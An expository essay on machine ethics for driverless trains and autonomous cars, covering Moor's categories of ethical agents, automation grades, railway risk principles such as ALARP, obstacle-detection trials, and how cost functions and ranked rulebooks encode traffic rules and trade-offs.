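# Explicit ethics in autonomous vehicles and driverless trains, and what artificial moral agency would require

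## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build computers and robots that take ethical considerations into account when they act. Driverless trains were an early example. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observed that these trains were already common at airports and were starting to appear on the metros of London, Paris and Copenhagen. They then described a runaway train whose computer has information that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other, and asked whether the system should use that information to select a track.

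No train of the time did this. The three authors (a philosopher of cognitive science, a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre and a consultant on decision-making software) called the trains "ethically oblivious". They asked whether software engineers can and should make such systems represent the ethical side of a situation explicitly. A system does this when it stores ethically relevant facts, rules or values and uses them itself to choose an action. An engineer who caps a train's speed to protect track workers has an ethical reason for doing so, but the train's computer stores only the speed limit.

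Allen and colleagues thought that ordinary product safety does not cover all this. A toaster that catches fire is not to blame, though its designers may be, and the same is true of an automatic system that does harm unknowingly. But a machine's blamelessness is little comfort to the people it might hurt. They argued that to minimise harm, a system must take account of the harm its actions could cause and choose accordingly. Their argument rests on the complexity of modern machines. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute parts to a machine, no single person may grasp how the parts will interact, and engineers commonly find that they cannot predict what the whole will do in a new situation.

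The argument depends on that last claim. If designers can foresee every situation that matters, they can program the safe response in advance, and the machine doesn't need to consider consequences. The paper also confidently claims that most passengers would want human judgment in some crises, however good the safety record of driverless trains became. It cites no survey, only the history of public resistance since London first tested driverless trains in 1964.

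### Three separate questions

The 2006 article raises three questions that later writers often treat as one: whether engineers can represent ethics in a machine in a way that works, whether they should, and whether the resulting machine would be a moral agent in the sense that a person is.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, James Moor (2007) used an everyday example to distinguish what a robot can decide from what it should decide. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would still have good reason to choose for herself. He thought there could also be good reason to let a machine decide. The human relief effort in New Orleans went badly after Hurricane Katrina, and a machine might have distributed aid more competently and with less bias.

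Allen and colleagues set aside the question of real moral agency. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but thought engineers could proceed whatever the answer. Their goal was to get machines to "act as if they were moral agents". Their name for such a machine, "artificial moral agent", has caused confusion because writers use it in two senses. In the weak sense, it means a machine that makes moral decisions and behaves as if it were moral, which is what Allen and colleagues proposed to build in 2006. In the strong sense, it means a machine that people could properly hold responsible for what it does. Working out what the strong kind would require takes moral philosophy as much as engineering.

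### The trolley case and the theories it divides

The train with the workers and the child is a variant of the trolley case, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

Philosophers change the details to find out which ones matter. Wallach's 2009 essay *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes the best-known result. Most people say they would throw a switch to send the train towards one person instead of five. Only a small percentage say they would push a large man off a bridge to stop the train, even though this would also kill one person to save five. So most people consider more than the number of deaths. Wallach added that a robot on the bridge could jump off itself, an option few humans would find appealing.

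Whether cases like these should guide the design of real vehicles is a matter of dispute. As thought experiments they have a narrower use, which is to pull ethical theories apart. Three families of theory come up again and again in machine ethics:

- **Utilitarian ethics**, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, judges an action by its consequences and favours whichever one produces the most well-being overall.
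- **Duty-based ethics**, whose best-known exponent is Immanuel Kant, holds that people have duties, such as the duty not to kill, which a good result does not cancel.
- **Virtue ethics**, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and asks what a person of good character would do.

A utilitarian counting lives would send the train towards the child, but one counting years of life might hesitate, because the child has more years to lose than any one of the workers. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to kill would care a good deal about which track the train is already on, because diverting it is something the system does and leaving it alone may not be. The 2006 article does not specify the track.

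Once engineers have chosen an ethical theory, they still have to build it into a machine. The same three authors had sorted the possible methods a year earlier, in *Artificial morality* (2005), and their labels are still used. In top-down design, engineers write rules or a whole ethical theory into the system, which then applies them to particular cases. In bottom-up design, the system learns acceptable behaviour from experience or examples, without explicit rules. Hybrid design combines the two, usually by fixing some values in advance and letting the system learn how they apply. Not every theory fits a single method. Utilitarian and duty-based ethics suit top-down design, but Wallach, in a later talk at the Carnegie Council, described virtue ethics as a hybrid because it draws on both general ideals and long practice.

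Engineers who work top-down tend to treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. The system may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one when something else matters more. Allen and colleagues noted that ethicists have long made the same distinction between absolute duties and "prima facie" duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. They also noted that such a machine behaves inoffensively only as long as the situations it meets fit the constraints its designers thought of.

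### Moor's four kinds of machine

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in a paper in the same 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the driverless-train article. Most later work on the subject uses his terms. The account below is the one he gave in 2007.

An **ethical impact agent** is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's examples include Qatar's robot camel jockeys, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders. A driverless metro train that gets night-shift workers home safely would also qualify.

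An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. The design prevents certain wrongs, although the machine has no representation of right or wrong. Moor's examples include cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground and cash machines that pay out the correct amount. A train that cannot pull away while its doors are open is also an implicit ethical agent. Some machines of this kind are bad, such as a computer that a virus has caused to send spam.

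An **explicit ethical agent** can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor says it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. The imaginary train of 2006 would qualify if it considered the workers and the child and chose a track using a principle about harm. Moor could cite only fictional examples, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.

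A **full ethical agent**, in Moor's sense, makes ethical judgments across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). No train or car is close to having these features. On a conventional railway the driver is the full ethical agent, and a train could take over that role only if it had these features itself.

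Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agency. He thought full agency was too ambitious, at least for now, and implicit agency too modest for machines that were gaining autonomy.

The border between implicit and explicit agents matters most for vehicles, and it is not sharp. Moor conceded in 2007 that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had general principles. Both qualifications are worth keeping, though Moor's plainer 2009 magazine article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, omits them. A car that always slows to a fixed speed outside a school is an implicit agent. If the car instead set its speed by estimating how likely a child was to run into the road and how badly it would hurt that child, it would still have no concept of wrongdoing, but facts about harm would enter into its choice. Examining what the software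 stores and how it uses that information is more useful than arguing over the label.

The labels are also applied inconsistently. In his Carnegie Council talk, Wallach used the camel jockeys to illustrate implicit agents, although Moor had classed them as ethical impact agents. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether the four categories can still help regulators now that the European Union has an AI Act.

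### Operational and functional morality

Moor sorts machines mainly by what goes on inside them, while Wallach and Allen, in their book *Moral Machines*, placed more weight on what the designers can foresee.

Wallach explained in *The Conscience Of The Machine* (2009) that a machine is operationally moral to the extent that its designers can predict all the situations it will meet and build in suitable behaviour. Once a machine acts in circumstances they cannot predict, it needs functional morality, meaning it must itself process a range of moral considerations when choosing what to do. An article in Yale Scientific illustrated the step from operational to functional morality with a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can anticipate that a patient will sometimes refuse medication and program a response. As the robot gains autonomy and becomes sensitive to more features of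 a situation, it will meet cases for which nobody has programmed a response.

Wallach and Allen placed machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, and a machine can score high on one and low on the other. This makes the category of functional morality wider than its definition suggests. They counted an aircraft autopilot as functionally moral because it acts with considerable autonomy, although ethical considerations play almost no part in what it does. By that reasoning, a driverless train might qualify too. By the test of foresight, however, a train on a closed line whose designers have listed every hazard is only operationally moral. The test of foresight is more useful here because it bears directly on the 2006 argument. The case for putting ethics into the machine gets stronger as its designers become less able to predict what will happen.

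### How automatic the vehicles are

"Driverless" covers a range of arrangements. The railway industry uses Grades of Automation (GoA), which depend on how much of the work staff still do. For cars, the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The two scales were developed separately, so the same number means different things on each.

| Number | Trains (Grade of Automation) | Cars (SAE level) |
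|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver runs the train on sight, like a tram in street traffic | A person drives; the car at most warns or briefly intervenes |
| 1 | A driver runs the train; equipment enforces signals and speed limits | The car steers or controls its speed, and a person does the rest |
| 2 | The train runs itself between stations; a driver in the cab starts it and handles problems | The car steers and controls its speed; a person must watch at all times |
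| 3 | No driver; an attendant on board handles doors and emergencies | The car drives in certain conditions; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | No staff needed on board | The car drives itself within set areas or conditions and needs no one to take over |
| 5 | (no such grade) | The car drives itself wherever a person could |

By this scale, not all the trains in the 2006 article were driverless. London's Central line was GoA2 because, as the article acknowledged, human drivers stayed in the cab while computers drove the trains.

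Trains at GoA4 have since become common. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* put the worldwide total at 1,686 km in 2023, citing a study by the International Association of Public Transport and the consultancy Roland Berger. The total has grown quickly since then, especially in China. IT之家's *全自动无人驾驶地铁加速普及* (2026), citing the country's urban rail association, reported that mainland China had 71 fully automatic lines in 25 cities at the end of June 2026, with 1,925 km running at GoA4. That is more than the 2023 worldwide total, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of line. Sydney extended its driverless line to 66 km on 30 October 2026 by converting a 130-year-old railway, as OKDiario's *Una vía de tren de 130 años convertida en metro sin conductor* (2026) reported.

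Trains on the newest lines do much of their work without staff. On Wuhan's Line 12, a ring of almost 60 km that opened in full in October 2026, the trains start up each morning, run their own technical checks and leave the depot. According to Antena 3's *Chinezii au inaugurat o linie circulară de metrou SF* (2026), they also handle braking, doors and departures, while cameras and other sensors monitor the track. Staff in the control centre can still take over a train remotely. GoA4 trains can also carry staff. A photograph in Global Times' *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) shows an employee in the cab of one, monitoring how it runs.

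By 2025, Level 4 taxis were carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, including Waymo's in Phoenix and San Francisco and Baidu's in Wuhan. Their task differs from that of a driverless metro train, although both are numbered 4. A metro operator can fence off the line and put doors along the platform edge, but a taxi company has to send its cars out among cyclists, delivery vans and children, whose behaviour no designer can list in advance.

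## How driverless railways build in values without representing them

People settle much of the ethics of a driverless railway while they design the line, when they weigh harms against costs. A metro operator can keep cyclists and children away from its trains, for example, because somebody decided to pay for a tunnel or a fence. The train, an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, only carries out these design decisions.

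### What the parts of a metro settle in advance

In *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes in detail what it expects of a line with GoA4 passenger trains. Its basic requirement is that the whole system should be at least as safe, for passengers and staff, as one with human drivers and signallers.

Segregated track keeps people and trains apart. The city or transport authority that pays for the line chooses whether to segregate it, and so decides how much to spend on protecting people who may have no right to be on the track. The regulator adds rules for people who work there. They may not routinely work near unattended trains, and if they have to, the trains normally stop running unattended. A train also may not continue unattended when there is good reason to suspect that someone is on the track. Under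 these rules, the five railway workers in the 2006 example could be in the path of an automatic train only if an earlier safeguard had failed.

Platform doors close off the edge, where passengers could fall or jump. They are expensive, above all in old stations, so the railway's funders have to decide whether the lives saved would justify the cost. The Office of Rail and Road does not insist on platform doors, and an operator may instead install equipment that detects obstacles on the track ahead and in the gap between train and platform. Either way, the train cannot leave until every door is closed, secured and clear. If something blocks a door, the doors reopen, and after a set number of failed attempts to close, they stay open until an authorised person has recorded the cause and confirmed that it is safe to continue. A trapped coat can therefore delay a full train, and the engineers who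 chose the number of attempts and the regulator that wants a person to clear the fault decided beforehand that the delay was worth it.

The interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. If a signaller tries to put two trains on a collision course, it will not authorise the move, the trade magazine Rail Engineer explained in a report on a seminar about ethics in transport engineering. Signalling engineers fixed this hard constraint when they wrote the logic for the line, so it holds even when a train is late or a signaller is impatient.

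Automatic train protection keeps each train within the stretch of track that the signalling system has assigned to it. It continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before the end of that stretch, and applies the brakes if the train goes faster. A separate system drives the train, but the protection system can override it. The moral choice is in the braking assumptions. Assuming slippery rails and weak brakes makes collisions less likely but keeps trains further apart, so the line carries fewer people. Signalling engineers choose the safety margin, within standards that industry committees wrote.

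Engineers design railway systems so that an equipment failure, such as a broken wire or a lost radio link, stops the train just as a red signal would. The regulator also expects a GoA4 train to brake by itself when it detects a derailment. In both cases, designers assume on behalf of everyone on board that a stationary train is a safe one.

Stopping a train is usually safe, but the regulator's own principles allow for exceptions. If a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, controllers direct the train to the next suitable point where emergency services can reach it, rather than stopping it at once. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people from the British industry for *Insights from Railway Professionals*. One of them, a union safety officer, objected more broadly that stopping trains leads people to drive instead, which raises the total risk that day. The officer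 thought the industry ought to discuss this. Any extra deaths would happen on roads, outside the range of a train's sensors.

### How much safety is enough

Each of these safeguards costs money, and none removes all risk. European railways have three well-known principles for deciding when a risk is low enough.

In Britain the principle is ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Rail Engineer, the judge Sir Charles Haddon-Cave told the seminar that it means weighing a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. The law requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

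Suppose platform doors at a group of stations would cost £6 million, last 30 years and prevent 0.05 deaths a year. Over their lifetime they would prevent 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 deaths, so the cost would be £6 million ÷ 1.5, or £4 million per death prevented.

British transport planners compare such a figure with the value of a prevented fatality, which in recent years has been somewhat over £2 million. This value is based largely on what people say they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

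The doors therefore cost a little under twice the benchmark, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. The answer is less clear under ALARP, because no statute defines the multiple that counts as gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for high ones. By those factors, the operator would struggle to justify leaving the doors out. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of lives saved. If the doors prevented only 0.01 deaths a year, the cost per death prevented would be £20 million, and the operator could probably refuse to install them.

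Refusing to spend money on a safety measure can be the ethical choice. According to Rail Engineer's account of the seminar, politicians who announce after an accident that money is no problem are often acting unethically, because the same money could reduce risk more elsewhere.

ALARP leaves open who bears the remaining risk. Suppose the platform doors save passengers but require repair crews to work at the track edge every night. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, called such a shift risk transfer and argued that designers must justify it explicitly, even where the total risk falls. They found that much safety guidance outside the nuclear industry applies ALARP only to the total risk. Designers could instead try to reduce every risk by a similar amount, or keep reducing the largest risk until all of them are at a similar level. The second approach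 favours whoever is in most danger, even when the same effort would save more lives elsewhere.

The French principle is GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. The word "overall" lets designers accept more of one risk in return for less of another. The British regulator makes a similar demand, in addition to ALARP, that automation should match human staff. The comparison's weakness is that it takes the old level of safety as given, whether or not it was acceptable.

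German engineers developed a third principle, minimum endogenous mortality, which limits the risk to each individual. Endogenous deaths are deaths from causes inside the body, such as disease. In developed countries the rate is lowest among children of about 5 to 15, at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. The fraction is small because people are exposed to many technical systems at once. The cap applies whatever it costs to meet, so a railway cannot justify putting a few people in great danger by citing a large benefit to everyone else. ALARP's arithmetic alone would not rule that out, so British regulators treat very high individual risks as intolerable whatever the cost.

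Engineers then turn the accepted risk into a tolerable hazard rate for each piece of equipment, which is how often it may fail dangerously per hour of operation. This rate determines the equipment's safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous running. Interlockings and train protection normally have to meet SIL 4. By this stage the calculation no longer includes deaths or money, and the programmer works to a number and a set of prescribed methods.

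### Why a train seldom faces the choice of 2006

The imaginary train of 2006 had to choose a track, but a real train cannot steer. Its path depends on movable rails called points, which signalling staff or an automatic route-setting system control through the interlocking. Hunter and colleagues described a signalling officer who sets each train's route and tells the driver how to react to hazards the driver cannot see. Once a train is approaching along a set route, the interlocking normally locks the points, because points that move under a train can derail it. An onboard computer with information about the workers and the child could use it only to brake.

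Braking is rarely a dilemma, but it is slow. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, estimated stopping distances for a Dutch passenger train. If *v* is the speed, *t* the time the equipment takes to react and *a* the deceleration, the distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

With a reaction time of one second and full braking at 1.1 metres per second squared, the train needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 580 metres from 125 km/h. At 80 km/h, it cannot stop before reaching a person standing 200 metres ahead, regardless of its computer's output.

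The people who set the route can still have to make the choice. In June 2003, 31 Union Pacific freight cars, loaded mainly with lumber, rolled out of a yard at Montclair, California, with nobody on board and ran towards Los Angeles. Dispatchers wanted to keep the cars out of the busy yards ahead, where they thought there might be a passenger train, so they diverted them onto a side track in the city of Commerce, through points designed for about 15 mph. The cars derailed and crashed into houses, injuring some residents but killing nobody.

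The Commerce runaway closely resembles the trolley case, because the diversion endangered people beside the other track to protect people further down the line. Railways can therefore face such a choice. This one arose because freight cars rolled away from where the crew had left them. The cars had no driver or on-board computer, so dispatchers had to choose, with little time and only a rough idea of who was where. Explicit ethical software for a case like this would belong in the control room, where it could estimate the danger on each available route. Runaways are less likely on a GoA4 metro, because a train's brakes come on when it loses power or control, but the route is still chosen outside the train.

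### What open track changes

Much of the safety of a driverless railway comes from closing the line to keep people off the track. On a railway that crosses roads and fields, the operator cannot keep everyone out, so a driverless train has to detect what is ahead.

The Dutch trial tested this on a passenger train that the operator Nederlandse Spoorwegen and the manufacturer CAF had adapted, with funding from the EU programme Europe's Rail. Braakman and colleagues reported 49 automatic runs totalling about 392 km between June and September 2025. Most of the driving was on the eight-kilometre line between Hengelo and Enschede, which has level crossings and ordinary traffic. The train carried no passengers, and a safety driver was ready to take over.

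A neural network searched the camera images for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. Other software estimated each object's distance and its position relative to the rails. The train stopped for an object on the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed down for one between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the track.

The software acted on the closest object in these zones. It put all people in one class, with no separate categories for children or workers in safety vests, because the developers had decided that the train should react to everyone in the same way. With this software, the train of 2006 would have braked for the nearest person on its track without identifying that person as a child or as one of five workers. Treating everyone alike is a moral position, although the developers adopted it here as a simplification.

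The team took another position when it graded the network's errors, reserving the highest severity for missed obstacles that could damage the train. It also rated missing a person as serious, but noted that this would not affect the train's integrity. An engineer responsible for passengers could defend that order because a derailment may kill many of them, though someone standing on the track might disagree. The ranking guided the developers, but the train does not use it to choose an action.

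The cameras' range was too short for normal speeds. In stationary tests, the stereo camera consistently detected a person at up to 50 metres. A second set of sensors, including lidar (which measures distance with laser light), reached 70 metres, but the team did not use it in the moving tests. The team calculated that the train could stop within 50 metres from 34 km/h, with no room for error. To keep the software's safety distance of 15 metres from a person, the train could travel at only about 28 km/h on a line with a limit of 125 km/h.

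The team suggested considering a 30 km/h limit outside the stations and yards. At that speed the eight kilometres would take at least 16 minutes, while the test runs took 9 to 13 minutes including a stop. Somebody would have to decide whether the added safety was worth the extra time, just as somebody decides whether to pay for platform doors.

Once the software was stable, the team reported no missed obstacles in the tests. The tests took place in daylight and good weather, at about 20 km/h, and the "person" was a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest. This was a reasonable test for a shunting yard, where most people on the track are workers in such vests, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a child on a level crossing at dusk.

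A detector also has to be reliable enough to certify. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, modelled one for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They aimed for SIL 3, which here meant fewer than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours. They justified this target partly by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. The likely number of victims therefore helped set the reliability target, although the detector does not calculate that number when it operates.

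The design relies on redundancy. Each module has two channels with separate cameras and processors, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module reports one too. Three such modules feed a further unit, which brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree.

In their worked example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They assumed that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. One module alone would then fail dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, far too often. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs.) For all three modules to miss the obstacle together, the rate is:

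2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target, but it comes from a model and depends heavily on the modules failing independently. If more than about one obstacle in 830,000 defeated all three modules at once, as a person lying under a dark tarpaulin might, the detector would fail to meet its target. Gleirscher and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed a statistical test that compares which parts of an image each channel relied on. They expected the sensors to detect fog or snow that blinded both channels, and the train would then stop.

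In certification, an independent body confirms that a system complies with regulations, usually by reference to technical standards. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that most of these standards cover little about autonomy. The European railway standards let engineers use redundancy against random hardware faults, but make no allowance for errors that a neural network has learned. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turned to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that does allow for such errors.

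Drivers do more than look for obstacles. Hunter and colleagues' interviewees stressed that a driver must know the signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres before reaching them, and the researchers put the time needed to learn a first route at 13 to 18 months. Drivers may also override a signaller or guard if they have a good enough reason, and designers of an unattended train would have to replace that discretion or give it up. The interviewees welcomed technology that helps drivers but did not think the railway was ready to do without them. The researchers reached them through the drivers' union ASLEF, whose members have jobs at stake, so their account of what the job involves is more useful than their doubts, which are weak evidence that full automation cannot work.

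A driver may also notice that the train has hit something. Without a driver, a train could run over a person and continue to the next station. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, fitted 42 sensors to a freight wagon and rolled it over 60 objects, including steel, wood, roof tiles and animal bones. A neural network used the vibrations to distinguish these events from ordinary jolts, such as those at points, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. Two simpler methods reached 85.3% and 88.6%.

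There is reason to be cautious about the near-perfect figure. Herrmann and colleagues warned that with so few events the network may have overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the test data. The wagon also never went faster than 15 km/h. Objects that a train pushes aside remain hard to detect, and the researchers noted that such an object could be a living being.

### Fire, stalled trains and passengers who let themselves out

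Stopping a train protects people only if they are safe where it stops. The Office of Rail and Road therefore sets out what should happen when a train stops somewhere unsafe, or when passengers lose trust in it.

If there is a fire on board, the alarm must alert controllers and immediately show them pictures from the relevant cameras. Operators need plans for prompt evacuation and the most effective means of escape. If the fire is on the line, for example in a station or tunnel, an unattended train may not enter the affected area unless a competent person authorises it. That person must first record what is suspected to have caused the fire, that it poses no risk to the train, and that it is safe to continue.

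If a train stalls, the operator must follow a plan agreed in advance. Either the train continues in a restricted mode, or staff make the track safe and go out to it. Controllers must be able to speak to passengers in every carriage for as long as it would take to manage the worst foreseeable incident. The operator also needs an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line. This plan should spare passengers long waits on a stationary train and must be at least as effective as having staff on board.

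Passengers who force a door and climb down instead of waiting for the plan could touch a live rail or be hit by another train. When sensors detect such a door opening, the train must make an emergency stop, the electrical supply must be switched off, and controllers must receive an alert so that they can stop other trains too. Nobody may restart the train until an authorised person has recorded the cause and confirmed that the danger is over. The regulator accepts that one impatient passenger can therefore delay many others.

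The regulator's document reproduces a table from an international standard that assigns each basic function of train operation to staff or equipment. At GoA4, equipment performs every function alone except detecting and managing emergencies, which the standard allows it to share with staff in the control centre. A controller who sees smoke in a carriage may still have to decide whether a train in a tunnel should stop or keep going.

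## Rules and ethical controllers, with a burning train as the example

Engineers could let the train make that decision. They would have to write a rule such as "stop if there is a fire" in a form that software can apply, and then specify when to override it. Much of the work on how to do this concerns cars, which face conflicting rules every day. One ordinary case is enough to compare the methods. A delivery van has stopped in a car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid center line, which drivers may not normally cross. The car can wait behind the van or cross the line to pass it.

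### Constraints and costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The software predicts the results of different steering and braking commands, gives each result a cost, and issues the commands with the lowest total. For a car that should follow a path smoothly, the cost might be:

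*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*² + *C*₂ Σ |Δ*δ*|

Here *e* is the car's distance from the intended path at each moment of the prediction, and Δ*δ* is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next. The engineers choose the weights *C*₁ and *C*₂. If they raise *C*₂, the car steers more gently but strays further from its path.

Engineers can include a traffic law by adding another term to the sum. Suppose crossing the solid line adds 20 penalty points and each second of delay adds 1. If nothing is coming the other way, the car will cross when the predicted wait is more than 20 seconds.

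A hard constraint removes every path that crosses the line before the software compares costs, so the vehicle won't cross it no matter how long the van stays. Gerdes and Thornton likened costs to consequentialist ethics, which includes utilitarianism, and constraints to duty-based ethics.

The engineers simulated a blocked lane to show the difference between hard and soft constraints. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. This may be the safest result for the car, but its passengers are stuck and drivers behind have a larger obstacle to get round. When the engineers made the edges soft constraints, the car could pass. On a stretch of road where overtaking was allowed, they set a low penalty for crossing the centre line, and the car went round on the left. Where the car could not see far enough ahead to do this safely, they kept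 the penalty high, and the car used the hard shoulder. The ban on hitting other vehicles applied throughout.

Soft constraints also let the software choose a command when it cannot satisfy every rule. If the van pulls out so late that the car must either hit it or cross the line, a program with only hard constraints has no solution. With soft constraints, the program assigns a very high penalty to each breach and looks for the least bad option. Engineers can rank the rules by giving some breaches higher penalties.

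This works only up to a point, because when one cost is millions of times larger than another, the calculation can become unstable and produce jerky or extreme commands. That is one reason Gerdes and Thornton preferred to treat avoiding collisions as a constraint. They proposed that a car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and should not hit anything else unless one of the first two rules requires it. To follow these rules, the car has to recognise what kind of object is ahead, but it doesn't have to estimate injuries.

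They suggested treating traffic laws as costs, because people do. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a parked car, and Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other cars to stop completely. Gerdes later took a stricter view in Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars*. He argued that a car should break the law only when it must to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a double yellow line to miss a cyclist when nothing is coming. On this view, a car that can stop safely behind the van should wait, unless the local traffic code makes an exception for obstructions.

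Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments in which different design choices also changed how a real automated car behaved on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

### Ranked rules

Ranking the rules makes most of the weights unnecessary. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores every possible course of events by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The planner compares two courses of events on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

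Their example of a blocked lane has four possible paths and four rules:

| Path | Blocked by the van | Too close to the van | Crosses the line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| Cross the line | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| Cross the line on a longer path | No | No | Yes | Longest |

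Suppose the rule against being blocked comes first and the preference for a short path comes last. If keeping clear of the van ranks above staying in the lane, the planner rejects the first two paths. The other two are tied on the rule against crossing the line, so it takes the shorter one. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car squeezes past the van. Censi and colleagues got both results from their planning software by swapping these two rules. To make the car wait when the lane is too narrow to squeeze through, engineers would have to rank the rule against crossing the solid line above the rule against being blocked.

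In a strict ranking, better compliance with a lower rule cannot make up for a breach of a higher one. A car that ranks staying off the line above keeping its distance from the van will pass very close to the van, even if the driver might open the door. Engineers can allow trade-offs between two rules by giving them the same rank and adding their scores, but then they have to choose weights again. When Censi and colleagues did this for a lane change near a junction, the car's path depended on the weight they chose.

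Rulebooks can also leave some rules unranked on purpose. A government could rank the few rules it cares about most and let manufacturers rank the rest. Censi and colleagues wanted national or international regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Their own software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

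One of their tests shows why the order should be public. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 9.5² ÷ (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop and could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rule was to minimise collision speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When the engineers ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. This ranking protects the company from blame but makes the collision faster.

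### Breaking a rule well

Sometimes a car is right to break a rule, but it must then do so well. Philosophers call a duty that applies only once someone has broken another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, a person who breaks a promise ought to apologise, and a driver who crosses a solid line ought to return to the lane as soon as it is safe.

A yes-or-no rule treats all breaches alike, so once the car is over the line, nothing it does can make the breach better or worse. Censi and colleagues therefore used graded scores. In their example, the speed limit is 45 km/h. If the score is the time the car spends above it, a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. Engineers could score crossing the line in the same way, by time or distance.

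Lopez-Miguel (2023), in *Stop at red?*, used the term contrary-to-duty more loosely, for the breach itself, and proposed a way to put a number on it. A car meets a red light and can wait or drive through. Let *T* be the journey time without waiting, *r* the time the light stays red and *p* the probability of a crash if the car drives through. The method values arriving after *t* minutes at 1/*t*, and multiplies the probability of a crash by a risk-aversion factor, *M*. Leaving out two very small terms, the car stops if:

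*p* × *M* > 1/*T* − 1/(*T* + *r*)

The right-hand side is what the car gains by not waiting. For a 50-minute journey and a one-minute light, this is 1/50 − 1/51, or about 0.000392.

Lopez-Miguel chose *M* using a table in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The table combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Lopez-Miguel rated crashes from running red lights as frequent and able to kill one person, which is unacceptable under the table. To bring the risk down to "remote", Lopez-Miguel used a crash probability of 5 in a million. *M* must then be more than 0.000392 ÷ 0.000005, or about 78.4, for the car to stop at any light with at least that risk.

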